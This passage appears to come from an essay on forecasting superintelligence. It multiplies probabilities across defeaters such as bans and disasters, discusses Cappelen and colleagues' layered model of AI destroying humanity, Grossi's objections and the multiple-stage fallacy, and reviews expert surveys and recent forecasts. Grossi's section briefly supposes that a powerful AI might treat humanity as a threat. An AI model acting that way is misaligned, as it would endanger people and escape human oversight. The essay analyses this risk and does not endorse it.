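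But accelerants and obstacles don't simply cancel out. If superintelligence would arrive in 60 years anyway, an accelerant that brings it forward to 30 doesn't directly affect a forecast of whether it will arrive within 300 years, whereas a permanent obstacle would prevent it from arriving at all. An accelerant matters mainly because it leaves less time for something to go wrong. If a lasting defeater has a 1 per cent chance of arising each year, the chance that one arises is 45 per cent within 60 years and 26 per cent within 30.

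An accelerant can also weaken an obstacle that is already on the list. A forecaster might give a lasting ban a 20 per cent chance because chips are easy to track. The forecaster should lower that figure because someone might discover a way to train AI+ on very few chips, even though nobody can yet say what it would be.

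## How likely is superintelligence once defeaters are counted?

Someone can be nearly certain that there will be superintelligence absent defeaters and still doubt that there will be superintelligence. The probability of superintelligence is the probability that the capacity for it exists, multiplied by the probability of avoiding each lasting defeater, given that none earlier on the list has occurred. The capacity exists here if each system in Chalmers's series could build the next, up to AI++, as long as nothing interfered.

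Suppose a forecaster with a 300-year deadline chooses these numbers, which are invented:

- a 0.9 chance that the capacity exists
- a 0.8 chance that, if it does, nobody prevents superintelligence until the deadline, either by banning it or by declining to build it
- a 0.9 chance that, if nobody prevents it, no disaster stops it for that long
- a 0.85 chance that, if it gets past all of these, no unlisted obstacle stops it

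The product is 0.55. The calculation has no separate line for shortages because a shortage that people could overcome within 300 years would only cause a delay, and one they could never overcome would mean the capacity was missing.

This forecaster is 90 per cent confident in Chalmers's hedged conclusion but 55 per cent confident that superintelligence will arrive. The 35-point difference is the probability the forecaster gives to futures in which Chalmers's argument is sound but a defeater prevents superintelligence.

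Halving any input halves the result, so the inputs that matter most are the ones people are least sure about. The table varies one input at a time. The ranges are also invented, but they roughly reflect how much is known about each input.

| Input | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity exists | 0.6 | 37% | 0.98 | 60% |
| No lasting prevention | 0.5 | 34% | 0.95 | 65% |
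| No lasting disaster | 0.8 | 49% | 0.97 | 59% |
| No unlisted obstacle | 0.6 | 39% | 0.95 | 62% |

On these ranges, prevention matters most and disaster least. But someone persuaded by Thorstad's objections might put capacity at 0.2, which would lower the result to 12 per cent. The result could then never exceed 20 per cent, even with no chance of disaster or prevention.

### Two layers about building, two about surviving

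Cappelen and colleagues use the same kind of calculation to estimate the chance that AI destroys humanity. Their first two layers of safety, the technical and cultural plateaus, determine whether anyone builds extremely powerful AI. They correspond roughly to the lines for capacity and prevention above. The other two layers, alignment and oversight, matter only once such AI exists.

They work through the numbers for several imaginary forecasters. The table separates the two halves of each calculation, which they don't do themselves.

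| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Ban, if no technical plateau | Powerful AI is built | It then destroys humanity | Overall chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 81% | 81% | 66% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 72% | 30% | 22% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 67% | 72% | 48% |

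The last two forecasters nearly agree about whether powerful AI will be built, yet one thinks destruction is more than twice as likely as the other does. Conversely, someone who thought powerful AI was 90 per cent likely to be built, but only 7 per cent likely to destroy humanity if it was, would estimate about the same overall risk as the moderate optimist, who thinks it probably won't be built. We can therefore infer very little about whether someone expects superintelligence from their estimate of the risk of destruction.

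The figures for building powerful AI are also too high to use as forecasts of AI++ within centuries, because Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years and count AI as extremely powerful if it could threaten humanity's survival. They think millions of human-level systems might do that.

Small differences between the inputs compound. The pessimist gives each way of surviving a ninth of the probability that the strong optimist does, so the pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues describe this as a difference in the chance of survival, but the two chances of survival differ only by a factor of about three. They also imagine a hesitant pessimist who gives each way of surviving between a 5 and a 25 per cent chance, and they put the resulting risk of destruction at roughly 24 to 81 per cent. The lower figure should be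 32 per cent, because 24 per cent corresponds to an upper estimate of 30 per cent for each way of surviving, not 25.

Their main argument doesn't depend on any of these forecasts. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80 per cent chance of saving humanity, there is at least a 20 per cent chance that someone builds extremely powerful AI. To keep the overall risk below 5 per cent, alignment or oversight must then work at least 75 per cent of the time. This is correct, but the result depends heavily on the estimate for the plateaus. If they had a 96 per cent chance, the overall risk would be below 5 per cent even if powerful AI always destroyed humanity.

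### Grossi's objection

Grossi argues that the moderate optimist's 6.25 per cent is too low, because the layers depend on one another. The best way to control powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is itself aligned. Suppose that half the chance of successful oversight comes from such methods. Once alignment has failed, that half is gone, so oversight has a 25 per cent chance of working instead of 50. The overall risk rises to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 9.4 per cent. (Grossi calls this an increase of roughly a third, but it is a half.)

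He adds that banning powerful AI is a crude method of oversight. If oversight is equally likely to come from aligned AI, a ban or something else, only the third route remains once the first two have failed. The chance of oversight is then about 17 per cent, and the overall risk is 10.4 per cent.

As Grossi acknowledges, this doesn't show that the formula is wrong. Cappelen and colleagues already ask how likely oversight is to work given that alignment and both plateaus have failed. Anyone whose considered answer to that question is 50 per cent has no need to change it. Grossi's point applies to people who choose 50 per cent because they have no idea, and who are probably thinking about oversight in general. His own figures depend on how many methods he distinguishes and on the principle of treating them as equally likely, which he admits is controversial.

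Grossi's other objection, which is harder to fix by adjusting a number, is that trying for a ban can change the later layers even if the ban fails. If research funding disappeared after an accident and AI then became powerful anyway, mostly by improving itself, people might have only outdated methods of controlling it. He compares this to nuclear power, where he suggests the reaction to accidents held back safer reactors. A powerful AI might also treat humanity as a threat because people had tried to prevent it from existing.

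A forecast of whether superintelligence arrives can group together histories with different risks. For example, "no lasting prevention" covers both a history in which nobody tried to stop superintelligence and one in which governments tried and fell out over it. In the second, a treaty that collapsed amid accusations of cheating could make war more likely. A forecaster should therefore estimate the risk of disaster separately for each history.

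Grossi also doubts that anyone can put a number on unlisted possibilities, a complaint that applies equally to the 0.85 in the first example.

### Do long chains make estimates too low?

In August 2015, the American statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination, and supposed that Trump had a 50 per cent chance of clearing each. That made his overall chance less than 2 per cent. By the time Trump had cleared four of them, the same reasoning put his chance at 25 per cent, while prediction markets put it at about 74 per cent. He went on to win the nomination.

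Eliezer Yudkowsky used this case to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone makes an event look unlikely by dividing it into many steps. One cause is that people don't raise their estimates for the later steps enough once the earlier ones have succeeded. A candidate who has passed four steps is evidently stronger than the forecaster thought. Similarly, if governments had failed to stop AI+ after a serious accident, it would be reasonable to lower the estimated chance that they would stop AI++.

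People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities. Suppose that the forecaster in the first example splits prevention into treaties, national laws, court orders and voluntary restraint, and gives each a 90 per cent chance of not stopping superintelligence. The chance of avoiding all four is 66 per cent, down from 80 per cent only because the list is longer. Each figure would have to be about 95 per cent to bring the total back to 80 per cent. With ten obstacles, a 95 per cent chance of avoiding each gives 60 per cent overall and a 99 per cent chance gives 90 per cent, but few people can tell a 95 per cent chance from a 99 per cent one.

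A chain can also include steps that aren't necessary. Anyone who had treated brain emulation as a required step towards AI would have underestimated how likely AI was, because developers made most of their progress with machine learning instead.

But multiplying the probabilities is valid if the obstacles are independent and superintelligence has to get past all of them. With ten such obstacles and a 95 per cent chance of getting past each, the chance of superintelligence is about 60 per cent. Leaving out obstacles makes the estimate too high. Someone who considers only chips and algorithms, and gives superintelligence a 90 per cent chance of arriving, has estimated the chance that we will be able to build it.

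The layered model could be wrong in both directions at once. It calculates the chance that every way of surviving fails, so listing more ways tends to make destruction look too unlikely. Dung worries that leaving some out makes it look too likely. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel. A forecaster can at least estimate a group of obstacles both as a whole and one by one and, if the two estimates differ widely, work out which to trust.

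### Correlated defeaters

Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* describes a notorious case of multiplying probabilities as if the events were independent. Sally Clark, an Englishwoman, stood trial for murder after two of her babies died. A paediatrician squared the chance of an unexplained cot death in a family like hers, about 1 in 8,500, to get about 1 in 73 million. But siblings share genes and a home, so a second death is more likely after a first. The jury convicted her in 1999, and a court overturned the conviction in 2003.

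Defeaters may also go together, which would make it more likely that superintelligence avoids all of them. Suppose that, if the capacity exists, lasting prevention has a 20 per cent chance overall, lasting disaster 10 per cent and an unlisted obstacle 15 per cent. The result depends on how far they overlap:

| How the defeaters are related | Chance of avoiding all three | Chance of superintelligence |
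|---|---|---|
| They never occur together | 55% | 50% |
| They are independent | 61% | 55% |
| The less likely ones occur only where prevention does | 80% | 72% |

Once one defeater has ruled out superintelligence, a second makes no further difference, so overlap between defeaters makes superintelligence more likely. An AI accident that wrecked many laboratories and led to a permanent ban would be one example. But governments that trust one another are more likely to agree on a ban and less likely to go to war, so those two defeaters are less likely to occur together.

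These are the extremes, and weaker correlations matter much less. Suppose that half of all possible futures are cooperative, with a 35 per cent chance of a lasting ban and a 5 per cent chance of a lasting disaster. The other half are hostile, with a 5 per cent chance of a ban and a 15 per cent chance of a disaster. If bans and disasters are independent within each kind of future, the overall chance of avoiding both is 71.25 per cent. A forecaster who ignored the correlation would estimate 72 per cent, an error of only 0.75 percentage points.

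### What the expert surveys ask

The most widely quoted dates for human-level AI are conditional estimates. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey of 170 respondents from 2012 and 2013. Respondents were asked to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and to name the years by which they saw a 50 per cent and a 90 per cent chance that machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2040 and 2075. The later date excludes the 28 respondents who answered "never" for 90 per cent.

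They also asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of reaching that level. The median answer was 75 per cent, but 50 per cent among the most cited AI researchers.

The assumption clearly excludes a nuclear war that ends research. It is less clear whether it excludes a worldwide ban on AI, since the rest of science would continue and supporters of the ban wouldn't call it negative. Two people with identical beliefs could give different dates because they read the assumption differently. A smaller survey in 2011 had asked people to assume that "no global catastrophe" halted progress, which does not rule out a ban.

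AI Impacts has used the newer wording in its much larger surveys. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. They asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption." The answers to this question gave an even chance by 2047. For individual tasks, such as writing a hit song, they asked when one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to, and told respondents to ignore whether it would choose to. In Chalmers's terms, they were asking about capacity and setting motivation aside.

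Researchers gave such machines an even chance of existing by 2047, assuming that no defeater, such as a war or a ban, prevented them. Someone who accepts that estimate but sees a 10 per cent chance of such a defeater should put the overall chance at 45 per cent.

The same survey asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Their date for an even chance was 2116, although the question sounds nearly the same. The occupations question didn't mention disruption, and Grace and colleagues suggest that this might explain some of the gap. It probably doesn't explain much. Suppose the tasks question would have given an 80 per cent chance by 2116. For disruption alone to lower that to 50 per cent, respondents would have had to expect an almost 40 per cent chance of a disruption lasting until then. Those asked about occupations also had to think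 about particular jobs first, such as surgeon and lorry driver, which may have made full automation seem further away. A cleaner test would be to ask two random groups the same question, with and without the assumption of no disruption.

None of these questions is about AI++. In an earlier survey in the series, published in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), half the respondents gave the intelligence explosion argument at most a 40 per cent chance of being broadly correct, and 29 per cent gave it more than a 60 per cent chance. So researchers could agree on a date for human-level AI and still disagree about whether superintelligence would follow.

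The 2023 results are also outdated. Respondents expected AI to be able to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics in 27 years, but it was doing so within three. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but its October 2025 *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon". In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, still treated 2047 as the latest figure from a large expert survey.

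### More recent forecasts

Newer forecasts give much earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts from prediction markets and compute-based models centre on the 2030s. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, participants in its previous survey gave a median date of 2030 for AI that outperforms humans at every cognitive task. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and AI experts had underestimated it, while leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

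One of the most recent forecasts has its own version of the "absent defeaters" clause. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The term means roughly that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an AI-driven speed-up that large was below 4 per cent in even the most aggressive version of their own model.

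Their condition is narrower than the one in the surveys because it excludes a deliberate slowdown but not a war or a financial crash. It also excludes the outcome they call for, an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

An unconditional forecast has to include the chance of a slowdown. Suppose the superhuman researcher has a 70 per cent chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 10 per cent chance with one, and that a slowdown is 20 per cent likely. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 58 per cent. A one-year pause could make a forecast for 2027 wrong, so short-term forecasts are much more sensitive to regulation than Chalmers's is.

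Prediction markets come closer to an unconditional forecast. They pay out according to what happens, so traders have to allow for regulation, crashes and changes of mind as well as technical progress. But traders have little reason to allow for a nuclear war that would destroy the market, because they couldn't collect their winnings.

Sarma and colleagues recommend stating the conditions openly and asking how the expected dates would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios, because a government can't learn from a single probability whether its own decisions would make a difference. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and rejects the use of such numbers for estimating the risk of extinction. Forecasts of superintelligence have some of the same weaknesses because they also concern an unprecedented event. But a government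 can prepare for a possibility without settling how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan even if they think one unlikely.
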